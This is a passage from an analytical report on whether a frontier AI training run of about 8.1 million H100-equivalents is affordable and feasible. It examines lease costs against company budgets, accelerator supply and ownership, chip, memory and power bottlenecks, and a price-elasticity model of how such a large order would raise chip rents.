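Suppose a developer leases the run's 8.13 million H100s for three years at $2.35 an hour. It owes $167 billion a year, or $502 billion in total, which is six times the rent for the run itself. About $420 billion of this pays for the two and a half years after training ends. What the run really costs depends on what the chips earn in that time:

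> net cost = rent during the run + rent afterwards − what the chips earn afterwards

| Share of the later rent that the chips earn back | Net cost of the run |
|---|---|
| All of it | $82 billion |
| Three quarters | $187 billion |
| Half | $292 billion |
| None | $502 billion |

A three-year contract would probably have a lower hourly rate than a one-year contract, which would reduce all these figures. But the developer would still need a very large business to keep the chips busy. The cost of $167 billion a year is about twice Anthropic's current annualised revenue. In the second quarter, Anthropic made $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute of all kinds. At that ratio, the extra chips would require about $350 billion of additional revenue a year.

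Anthropic, for example, would find it hard to leave such a commitment early. In September, a draft of its prospectus listed at least $518 billion of planned spending, and Anthropic told investors that about 80% of this either couldn't be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of usage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Its minimum commitment to Amazon runs until 2036.

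The main exception is its contract with SpaceXAI, which is worth up to $120.5 billion and costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. From early 2027, either side can end it on 90 days' notice. These terms are close to what a developer would want for a single run, but the contract is too small, since six months of it costs less than $19 billion, under a quarter of the rent for the reference run. SpaceXAI could also give notice and take its chips back halfway through a 180-day run.

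Lenders also worry about what the chips will earn afterwards. In October, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays reporting by Fortune, Broadcom guarantees part of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment resells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom covers the difference, up to about $43 billion. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA noted that Google's TPUs, which Broadcom produces, are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them.

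A developer that owns its chips has no lease to end, but it still needs work for them after the run. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Forecasts Bigger Capital Costs Next Year* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, addressed this in October 2025. If very advanced AI took longer than he expected, he said, Meta would use the extra compute in its core business and, in the worst case, slow its construction for a while. That option gives Meta an advantage over a company that sells only AI models, but a limited one. The run's chips would rent for $167 billion a year, about 65% of Meta's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and better advertising seems unlikely to justify all of them.

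### Whether the run fits a real budget

The table compares the run's rent with several of these budgets, at the March and November 2026 rates for an H100.

| Budget | Amount | Run at $82 billion | Run at $104 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 | about $50 billion | 164% | 208% |
| Anthropic's cash after its share sale | about $237 billion | 35% | 44% |
| Meta's capital spending in 2026 | $135–145 billion | 57–61% | 72–77% |
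| Four large firms' first plans for 2026 | about $725 billion | 11% | 14% |

The percentages for Meta and the four large firms can mislead because they compare rent for half a year with capital spending on equipment that lasts for years. If Meta built all the capacity for the run itself, the GB200 version would cost about $257 billion, or nearly two years of capital spending at the 2026 rate. If it already had that capacity and was going to keep it anyway, the same run would cost roughly $28 billion to operate, plus any income the chips could have earned elsewhere. So at fixed prices, an owner passes the budget test if it wants most of the hardware for other reasons and can spread the purchase over a year or two, but fails if it has to justify the whole purchase with one model.

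Anthropic could pay for a 180-day lease in cash and have about $155 billion left, more than twice what its existing contracts require over the following year. But few suppliers would lease out 8 million chips for only 180 days. A three-year lease would raise Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments by more than half. The company could afford that only if it could roughly triple its revenue soon after the run and put nearly all the increase towards the rent.

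OpenAI can't pay for even the 180 days from its own cash. With roughly $32 billion left at the end of 2026 and another $40 billion to burn in 2027, it would need about $90 billion of new funding, around three quarters of what it raised in March.

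## How many accelerators exist, who controls them and how fast output can grow

The reference run needs the equivalent of 8.1 million H100s for 180 days, or 5.4 million if it trains in 8-bit format at 30% utilisation. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but some weren't running yet because chips must first be installed in servers and placed in a building with power. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If it takes six months, 12 million were. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, so 16 million seems the better estimate.

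Chip companies rarely disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI mostly infers sales from revenue, using estimates of each chip's price and share of sales. It estimates, for example, that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025, with a 90% interval of 461,000 to 638,000. Each B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so these count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, which it can check against Nvidia's own announcements, and least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips or count those Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, but neither omission should change the total much.

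Published growth rates differ mainly because they cover different years. In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth by a factor of 3.3 a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). That period includes 2023, when sales grew at a rate of about six times a year following the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024, according to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the growth of total capacity over a year at 2.6 times.

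The lower rates are more recent and probably a better guide to the next year or two. If the stock of 20 million H100-equivalents grew 2.6 times in 2026, it would reach about 52 million by the end of the year, with about 42 million running.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Estimates of about two thirds probably refer to a date in between or leave out Oracle, the smallest of the five. Google owned about a quarter, or five million H100-equivalents, and Meta owned about 10%.

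The owner of a chip often doesn't decide what it is used for. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent out much of their hardware, and Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. That half serves outside customers as well as companies that pay to use Google's Gemini models. Meta keeps its chips for its own use, but in mid-2025 about half of them ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

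Epoch AI separately estimates how much compute the leading laboratories use, regardless of who owns it. Its central estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI, now called SpaceXAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 3.5 million, or 22% of the chips then running. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain because neither company discloses how much of its fleet its laboratory gets. DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

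These five laboratories did not use the remaining chips, roughly 10 million. Epoch AI hasn't broken that number down, but it lists smaller AI developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics as likely users. The reference run would have needed about four fifths of these chips.

The largest laboratories are taking a growing share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres by the end of the year, and inferred another fourfold increase in compute. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100-equivalents, and the hundredfold run would need more than all of them.

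OpenAI's internal forecast is "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts and the hardware is as efficient as Nvidia's GB300, OpenAI would have around 14 million H100-equivalents, and the run would use more than half of them for six months. Using this capacity would be much easier than renting chips elsewhere, if OpenAI can fund the expansion and is willing to take so much compute away from its customers and researchers.

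### What changes when Google sells TPUs

TPUs made up about a fifth of the AI compute shipped in the third quarter of 2025. Google designs them with the chip company Broadcom and until recently was the only direct customer. Other companies could only rent time on them through Google's cloud.

That has started to change. In 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that Google would sell complete TPU systems to several outside customers and that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs. A million current-generation TPUs would cover more than a quarter of what the reference run needs. Anthropic has since arranged to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. At the current TPU's power consumption, that capacity would be about 4 million H100-equivalents.

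Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and twice the compute it shipped in the previous quarter. Shipments to both Google and Anthropic are increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

Sales of TPUs to outside developers give a developer that can commit years ahead a second large supplier besides Nvidia. They do little for a developer that wants millions of chips for six months, because Google's partners sell the output so far in advance. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two investment firms have arranged to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. That would be enough power for about three simultaneous reference runs on GB300s, but all of it is already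 allocated. TPUs need the same kinds of memory and packaging as Nvidia's chips, so selling them to outsiders affects who gets accelerators more than how many there are.

### How much of the supply the run would take

Whether the run looks feasible depends on what supply it is compared with. The whole stock is the right comparison for a government that could override existing contracts. A company that orders early enough to be near the front of the queue might look instead at the flow of new chips. For most buyers, the right comparison is contestable supply, which means the accelerators a new buyer could obtain in the period because they are not under contract and their owner isn't keeping them.

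Epoch AI's figures imply sales of about 8 million H100-equivalents in the second half of 2025. If sales grew 2.5-fold in a year, they would reach about 20 million in the second half of 2026.

Nobody seems to publish an estimate of contestable supply, so the one below is only an illustration. It has two parts:

- **New chips.** About two thirds of the compute shipped in the third quarter of 2025 came from Nvidia and AMD, which sell to outside customers. Suppose a fifth of their output has no buyer yet when the developer places its order.
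- **Expiring leases.** Suppose the five largest owners release nothing, and everyone else leases out their chips for two and a half years on average. A fifth of those chips would then become free every six months.

| Supply | Late 2025 | Run's share | Late 2026 | Run's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accelerators sold | 20 million | 41% | 52 million | 16% |
| Accelerators running | 16 million | 51% | 42 million | 19% |
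| New accelerators in half a year | 8 million | about 100% | 20 million | 41% |
| Contestable supply (illustration) | 1.8 million | about 450% | 4.5 million | about 180% |

In late 2026, the same run needs a sixth of the world's accelerators, which is nearly twice as many as a new buyer could get. That contestable supply could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If 10% of new Nvidia and AMD chips are unsold and leases last three years, it is 2.9 million, and the run needs 280% of it. If 40% are unsold and leases last one year, it is 9.9 million, and the run needs 82%. Training in 8-bit format at 30% utilisation would lower the central estimate from 180% to 120%, still more than a new buyer could get.

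Large blocks of chips sometimes become available. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of a second site. The reference run would need 27 sites the size of Colossus 1.

If sales kept growing 2.5 times a year and the same fractions stayed available, contestable supply would reach about 11 million in the second half of 2027, enough for a developer that waited until then to do the run. But the fractions might well shrink as OpenAI and Anthropic sign more long contracts, and sales can keep growing at that rate only if several industries expand together.

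### From wafer to data centre

An accelerator starts as a wafer, which is a disc of silicon. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that dominates advanced chipmaking, prints the circuits on it. The most advanced processes, called leading-edge, have names such as "3-nanometre" and "5-nanometre". TSMC then mounts the finished processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data quickly. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS. Other companies build the packaged chips into servers and install them in data centres.

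Producing accelerators with existing capacity is fairly quick. Epoch AI assumes that a chip's wafer is finished about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that the chip is packaged about eight weeks before the sale. Adding capacity takes much longer. Most of the times below come from Epoch AI's analyses of 2024 and 2025.

| Link in the chain | Time to expand | Recent state |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | about 2 years to upgrade a factory, 4–5 to build one | fairly loose in 2025, getting tighter |
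| Advanced packaging | capacity nearly doubled in 2025 | tightest in late 2024 and early 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | probably about 2 years for new lines | tightest since 2025, expected to last through 2027 |
| Server installation | weeks to three months | rarely the main delay |
| Data centres | 1–2 years, up to 3 for a very large site | depends heavily on power |
| Power | 2–3 years for a large plant, about 5 for a US grid connection | a limit in many places |

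The two-year figure for memory is an inference from advanced chip factories, which wait 12 to 18 months for equipment, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, and then need time to install it and reduce defects. New HBM lines need some of the same machines.

Memory is currently the tightest constraint on supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025. US export controls had cut off Chinese buyers at the end of 2024, but the four companies soon absorbed the supply this freed. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as an H200, so demand for memory grows faster than the number of chips. All three manufacturers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) have effectively sold out. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production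 lines and even for the ASML machines in them.

Money alone therefore can't produce many more accelerators within a year. A developer that pays more for HBM will mostly take it from another accelerator buyer, because hardly anyone else uses it.

The four companies used only about 11% to 12% of leading-edge wafers in 2025, and most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. An AI chip company can therefore get more wafers by outbidding Apple or Qualcomm, without waiting for a new factory. In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that two million H100s would take about 5% of the capacity of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. At that rate, the reference run's 8.1 million would have taken about a fifth. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses the newer 3-nanometre process, which has less capacity, so Epoch AI expects wafers to become a more serious limit over the next few years.

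Packaging capacity is a rough test of whether output can keep growing 2.5-fold a year. According to benchmarks collected by Epoch AI, TSMC could package 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 a year later and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. Based on the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew 87% in 2025 and 43% in 2026. To ship 2.5 times as much compute with 43% more packaging, chipmakers would have to get about 1.75 times as much compute out of each packaged wafer, or find other companies to do some of the packaging.

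Rubin might provide much of that improvement. Nvidia had begun shipping it by the autumn of 2026 but hadn't recorded any sales by the end of its July quarter, so the growth figures don't include it. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before the new generation. Growth of 2.5 times a year through 2027 seems possible, but it depends on Rubin arriving in volume and on memory makers keeping up.

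### Enough power for the run

The power that the run needs depends on which chips it uses. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and held about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 1.09 kilowatts each. At that ratio the run needs 5.9 gigawatts if it trains in 8-bit format at 30% utilisation, and 8.9 gigawatts in the starting case. Newer chips do more work per watt, and older ones do less:

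| Hardware | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | Power for 5.4 million | Power for 8.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 1.70 | 9.2 GW | 13.8 GW |
| Amazon's New Carlisle site | 1.57 | 8.5 GW | 12.8 GW |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.09 | 5.9 GW | 8.9 GW |
| GB300s | 0.83 | 4.5 GW | 6.8 GW |

New Carlisle, an Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses, is among the largest AI data centres in operation. Epoch AI puts it at about 1.1 gigawatts and 700,000 H100-equivalents, mostly from Amazon's own chips. The run would need eight to twelve campuses like it. Even with GB300s, the starting case would need more than six times New Carlisle's power.

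Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a single site would reach 8.1 million H100-equivalents around the spring of 2028. The plans known in June 2026 fall short of this trend. The largest, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, would have 3.7 million in January 2028, when the trend implies about 5 million. With its other sites in the same data, Meta would have about 5.5 million, just enough for the 8-bit version of the run if construction stays on schedule and Meta uses them for nothing else.

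The run can be split across several data centres, as Google reportedly did with Gemini Ultra. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large such a run could be. The sites have to exchange their updates to the model after each training step, and each exchange takes at least 0.11 seconds on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. That allows about 240 million steps in 300 days, enough for a run of 6e31 FLOP.

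The volume of data is a tighter limit than distance. With a single modern network switch at each site, a 300-day run could reach only about 3e28 FLOP, less than the reference run. But a developer can install many switches and fibres in parallel. Epoch AI expected connections fast enough for at least 3e29 FLOP by 2030, at a modest cost compared with the chips.

Finding 5 to 9 gigawatts of power is harder. By 2024, the average wait to connect a new power source to the US grid had reached five years. A transmission line typically took about ten years, and getting a transformer could take two. Gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, so some developers are likely to build their own supply. Spreading a training run over ten sites avoids the need for one enormous grid connection, but the run still needs the same total power.

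### Epoch AI's analysis of what is feasible by 2030

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2e29 FLOP, four times the size of the reference run, would be feasible by 2030. Its estimates for chips and power matter most here because it expected developers to reach those two limits first.

Epoch AI expected production of AI processors to grow between 30% and 100% a year, in line with packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and assumed that about a fifth of leading-edge wafers would go to AI. It also assumed that one laboratory would have between 10% and 40% of the world's chips and use about 80% of them for training. In the central case, that laboratory could put 100 million H100-equivalents into a run of 9e29 FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP.

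Power was more restrictive. Epoch AI expected US data centres to have about 30 gigawatts available for AI in 2030. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one run, the run would get about 8 gigawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need around 6 gigawatts if, as Epoch AI assumed, chips became four times as efficient as the H100, 8-bit training doubled efficiency again and the run lasted three times as long as Llama 3.1's 72 days. The bottom of Epoch AI's range for power allowed only 2e28 FLOP, less than half of the reference run, so even in 2024 it didn't treat the reference run as certain to be possible by 2030.

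Events since 2024 suggest that Epoch AI was too cautious about power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in July 2026. OpenAI expects to have at least 10 gigawatts in 2027, about as much as the 2024 analysis projected for the largest company in 2030. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's total includes sites outside the United States and the 2027 figure is only a plan.

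The chip estimate also looks reasonable so far. If one laboratory had a fifth of the world's chips and used 80% of them for training, the world would need about 625 million H100-equivalents for that laboratory to train on 100 million. The world's stock would have to grow about 1.9 times a year to reach that level by the end of 2030, starting from 52 million at the end of 2026. That is slower than the current 2.6 times a year, but four more years of such growth would require far more memory, power and money than the industry has today.

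The weakest assumption is that a laboratory could use 80% of its compute for training. If it could, a laboratory with a fifth of the world's 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 would have 8.3 million available for training, just enough for the reference run. OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training in 2025. If it has 7 million H100-equivalents, about 13% of the world total, the same share would give it 3.5 million. That is less than half of what the run needs, even if OpenAI did no other research.

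Epoch AI derived the 80% from a rule of thumb. If a developer splits its compute evenly between training and serving customers over time, and training compute grows fourfold a year, then most of its current fleet should be training the next model. OpenAI and Anthropic now have so many paying customers that this seems unlikely. If one run got only 20% of a developer's compute, the power estimate would fall from 8 gigawatts to 2. By Epoch AI's ratio for 2030, that would still be enough for about 7e28 FLOP, so the reference run would remain feasible by 2030, but a run of 2e29 FLOP would not.

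### Do larger orders take longer?

A year later, Epoch AI argued that this kind of growth would soon slow down. Its reasoning is that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase at once, because they don't know whether it will be profitable. They prefer to expand perhaps tenfold, release a product, look at the returns and then decide on the next step. Each step also takes longer than the one before, because a larger order runs into slower parts of the supply chain:

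| Compute investment by one laboratory | Main constraint | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about 6 months |
| About $3 billion | building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | very large data centres and power plants | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | upgrading a chip factory | about 2 years |
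| About $300 billion | building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2 times a year, and at that rate it would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for the longer lead times, Epoch AI expected one around 2035.

The hardware for the reference run would cost about $256 billion, close to the bottom row of the table, which implies that a developer that committed to it at the end of 2026 would wait until about 2031. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the order size that requires a new factory grows as the industry expands. Epoch AI compared a $300 billion order with TSMC's output in 2024, which it put at one to two million H100s. By late 2026, chipmakers were shipping about 20 million H100-equivalents every six months.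 The run now needs less than half of that six-month output, so a buyer that could displace other customers wouldn't have to wait for a new factory.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute spending is roughly tripling each year and Anthropic's is roughly quadrupling, so OpenAI hasn't slowed down as the argument implies, either. Large sites may also be arriving sooner. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but in its June 2026 data, the site reaches 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

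The size of the effect is uncertain. The article's best guess is a year per tenfold increase, but it also considers a smaller effect, comparing four months with eight. A determined company can shorten some of the waits: xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, while a project of that size normally takes one to two years. The argument applies to a laboratory's whole compute stock, so a single run can grow faster for a year or two if the laboratory gives it a larger share.

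The argument is more convincing for the industry as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than world supply because they started with a small share of it, around 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, their share starts at 20% and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. They would have 40% of the world's compute after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as world supply. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

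The delays that matter most for the reference run are in expanding memory production or upgrading a wafer factory, which takes roughly two years, and in building large data centres, which takes one to three. A developer that wants to start the run in mid-2027 has to take nearly all of its chips from other users. If it orders at the end of 2026 for a start in early 2029, manufacturers have time to add capacity, but the developer has to persuade them that someone will still want the output after the 180 days.

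## How one buyer's order changes the price

The $82 billion estimate for the reference run assumes that a developer could rent 8.1 million H100s at the same $2.35 an hour each that other companies pay when they rent far fewer. An order that large would raise the price. A simple price model can illustrate the increase, but only roughly, because it treats all accelerators as one product with one price, and nobody seems to have reliably measured its inputs.

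### A model of the price

Price elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. The model uses an elasticity e for supply and an elasticity d for the demand of all other buyers. Companies that own their chips count as buyers, because they give up the rent they could have charged for each chip they keep.

Suppose the market starts with a price of 1 and a quantity of 1. If the price rises to x, suppliers offer x^e chips and the other buyers want x^(−d). A new buyer wants a share s of the original quantity. The market balances when

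> x^e = x^(−d) + s

where x is the price multiple.

For the reference run, 0.4 is a reasonable value for s, because the run needs 41% as many accelerators as were sold in total by the end of 2025, which is also about 41% of likely sales in the second half of 2026.

If supply is fixed, e is 0 and the left side stays at 1. The developer takes 0.4, so the price has to rise until all other buyers together take only 0.6. With d = 1, that happens at 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 times the old price.

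| Supply | Other buyers' demand | Price multiple | Rent for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (e = 0) | d = 0.5 | 2.8 | $228 billion |
| Fixed (e = 0) | d = 1 | 1.7 | $137 billion |
| Fixed (e = 0) | d = 2 | 1.3 | $106 billion |
| e = 0.5 | d = 0.5 | 1.5 | $122 billion |
| e = 1 | d = 1 | 1.2 | $100 billion |

At the November rate of $2.95 an hour, the fixed-supply cases would cost between $134 billion and $289 billion.

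Even a modest supply response greatly reduces the price increase. When e and d are both 0.5, the price rises by about half instead of nearly tripling. Production rises by 22% and other buyers buy 18% less, which together cover the developer's 40%.

If a developer builds its own sites, a higher chip price raises only part of its total cost. In the GB200 version of the run, chips account for $107 billion to $137 billion of the $257 billion total. If chips cost 1.7 times as much and nothing else changed, the total would rise to between $328 billion and $348 billion, an increase of about a third.

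The fixed-supply cases also assume that other users would release eight million chips if the price were high enough. That is a strong assumption for an order that has to arrive within months, since the illustrative estimate of contestable supply in late 2026 was only 4.5 million. If the developer could draw only on those chips, s would be about 1.8, and with fixed supply the equation would have no solution, because no price would free enough chips. The developer would have to persuade companies with long leases to sublet their chips or give them up.

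### Why each further chip costs more than the last

The arithmetic is simplest when supply is fixed and d = 1. Other buyers then spend the same total whatever the price, because a price 10% higher makes them buy about 9% less. (When demand is more elastic than this, their spending falls as the price rises, as *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) shows in a lemma.)

Call the other buyers' spending 1 and the developer's spending B. Together they spend 1 + B on an unchanged number of chips, so the price is 1 + B. The developer's share of the chips is its spending divided by the price:

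> s = B ÷ (1 + B)

This is also its share of total spending. To get 40% of the chips, it has to provide 40% of all the money.

Before the order, the market in this example is worth about $205 billion over 180 days. A developer that adds $82 billion, enough to buy 40% of the chips at the old price, accounts for only 29% of the new total spending. It therefore gets about 5.8 million H100s instead of 8.1 million. To get all 8.1 million, it has to spend $137 billion.

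Rearranging the formula gives B = s ÷ (1 − s), so each extra percentage point of the chips costs more than the one before. The first 10% of the chips costs the developer 11% of what the market originally spent. Raising its share from 40% to 50% costs another 33% of that original spending, and raising it from 80% to 90% costs another 500%.

A small buyer can ignore this effect, because one more chip doesn't noticeably change the price. A large buyer pays for the extra chip and also pays more for all the others:

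> cost of one more chip = x + s × (increase in x per unit of s)

With fixed supply and d = 1, this works out to x². When the run takes 40% of the market, an H100-hour costs $3.92, but renting one more adds $6.53 to the developer's total bill, because it also raises the price of the hours the developer was already renting, by $2.61 in total. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, similarly assumes that the cost per chip is roughly constant for small purchases but rises sharply for investments that are large compared with world supply.

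A developer that looks only at the market price will therefore train too large a model. In this example, a run with 10% fewer chips for the same 180 days would cost 16% less.

The same effect changes some of the earlier comparisons. At a fixed price, extending the run from 180 to 270 days saved nothing, because the chip-hours stayed the same. But the longer run needs only 5.4 million chips instead of 8.1 million, or 27% of the market instead of 40%, which lowers the price multiple from 1.7 to about 1.4 and the rent from $137 billion to about $113 billion. Training in 8-bit format at 30% utilisation reduces both the number of chips and the chip-hours, so the rent falls to about $75 billion, a saving of 45% rather than the 33% estimated at a fixed price.

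The price increase doesn't apply to chips that the developer already owns or has leased at a fixed price. If it can take half the chips for the run from its own less urgent work, it needs only 20% of the market, and the price multiple falls to 1.25. The new chips cost $51 billion and the old ones still cost $41 billion, for a total of $92 billion. Having half the chips in advance avoids more than four fifths of the $55 billion that the price increase would otherwise add.

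This works only if the developer doesn't rent other chips for the work it interrupts. If it does, its total demand is as large as before. The developer also gives up more income by training, because it could have sublet its chips at the higher price. A lease protects it only until the lease ends, and SemiAnalysis points out that rental companies with shorter contracts can raise their prices sooner.

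### What is known about the elasticities

There seems to be no sound published estimate of how strongly the supply of accelerators or the demand for them responds to price. The closest evidence on demand is for the use of language models, where *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary short-run price elasticities just above one.

For chips, d could still be well below one. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue. If chip rents rose 10% and a company like Anthropic passed on only the extra cost, its prices would rise by 1.5% and its customers would use about 1.5% less. The elasticity of its demand for chips would then be around 0.15. It would be closer to one if the company raised its own prices by the full 10%.

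Other work also suggests that demand isn't very sensitive to price, although the evidence is thin. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, describes overall demand as inelastic. It found that hobbyists were much more sensitive to cost than businesses with important tasks. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) uses elasticities from 0.2 to 0.7 for AI computing, but assumes them from research on other digital services. With fixed supply and s = 0.4, that range alone gives price multiples from about 2 to about 13.

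The rental price of chips depends on the least valuable uses that still get them, such as free services and speculative experiments. Companies would probably cut many of these long before the price rose tenfold. SemiAnalysis argues that prices have a long way to rise before customers cut back, because AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, which is probably true of the best uses. The low-value uses may also become a smaller part of the market. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) suggests that demand will become less elastic as businesses build AI into important products, so that shortages would raise prices further, but it doesn't measure the effect.

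On the supply side, GATE provides a formula but no measurement. It assumes that the cost of expanding the world's compute rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. If total cost rises with the power χ of the amount bought, the cost of the last unit rises with the power χ − 1, so for very fast expansion

> e ≈ 1 ÷ (χ − 1)

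GATE considers values of χ above 2, which puts e below one. A value of 3 gives e = 0.5.

The elasticity of supply also depends on how long suppliers have to respond. Within a few months it is probably close to zero, since the four largest AI chip designers already used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). Estimates vary for how long it takes to add capacity. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no bottleneck lasts more than two or three years (*Jensen Huang*), while *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives three to five years for a new chip factory. Huang has an interest in reassuring customers and investors, but his estimate fits the two years it takes to upgrade an existing factory.

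If a developer needs the chips at once, the most realistic assumptions seem to be fixed supply and a d of 0.5 to 1, which give a multiple of 1.7 to 2.8. With at least two years' notice, a multiple of 1.2 to 1.5 seems more likely. Both ranges are judgements, and the first could easily be too low.

### When sellers ration chips

In the model, the price rises until supply and demand match. But Huang told Patel that Nvidia doesn't raise a quoted price because demand has grown, never sells to the highest bidder, and serves customers mainly in the order in which they place purchase orders. Nvidia may serve a later customer first if an earlier customer's data centre isn't ready.

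If Nvidia followed this policy strictly, a huge order would raise the price of its chips much less than the model predicts, but the developer would have to wait. If other customers had already ordered the next year's output, the developer would wait a year no matter how much it offered. A developer with finished buildings and enough power would have an advantage, although few companies could prepare the roughly seven gigawatts the run needs before they know when the chips will arrive.

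Nvidia's prices can still rise. *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, August 2026) reported that many servers with Nvidia chips would cost over 15% more from early 2027. Its unnamed sources attributed the increase to the cost of memory. This is consistent with Huang's narrower claim, since Nvidia could pass on higher costs without auctioning its chips. But an order for eight million accelerators would itself make memory scarcer, so the developer would still pay part of the resulting price increase.

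Rental companies that seldom change their posted prices also ration chips, so a large order can leave smaller customers without any while the posted price hardly moves. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that every type of GPU had sold out for on-demand rental, which requires no long contract, and that the customers who had them wouldn't give them back. Half the providers it asked had no H100s or H200s left, even for a cluster of 64.

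Rationing helps a developer that is early in the queue and can wait, but a late or impatient one has to rent from a company that already has chips and can charge whatever customers will pay. In early 2026, customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a B200 on short notice. That is about $6 per H100-equivalent hour, compared with $2.35 for an H100 on a one-year contract. The services differ, since Amazon can take back chips rented this way, but the gap gives some idea of what a place in the queue can be worth.

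Memory makers also choose among their customers. Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis* (2025) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to Samsung and SK Hynix late in 2025 to lobby for a share of their output. A manufacturer with several such customers might not sell 40% of its output to one developer at any reasonable price, because doing so would disappoint companies it expects to supply for decades.

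### Discounts and advance payments

Large buyers often pay less than the listed price. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes a 15% discount when it estimates the cost of large clusters, but it uses a single figure for lack of data and says the true discount probably varies widely. With fixed supply and d = 1, a 15% discount would lower the multiple from 1.7 to 1.4 and the run's rent from $137 billion to $116 billion.

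The developer gets the full benefit in that calculation only if the discount applies on top of its starting price. The $2.35 rate comes from negotiated contracts, so it may already include some of the discount.

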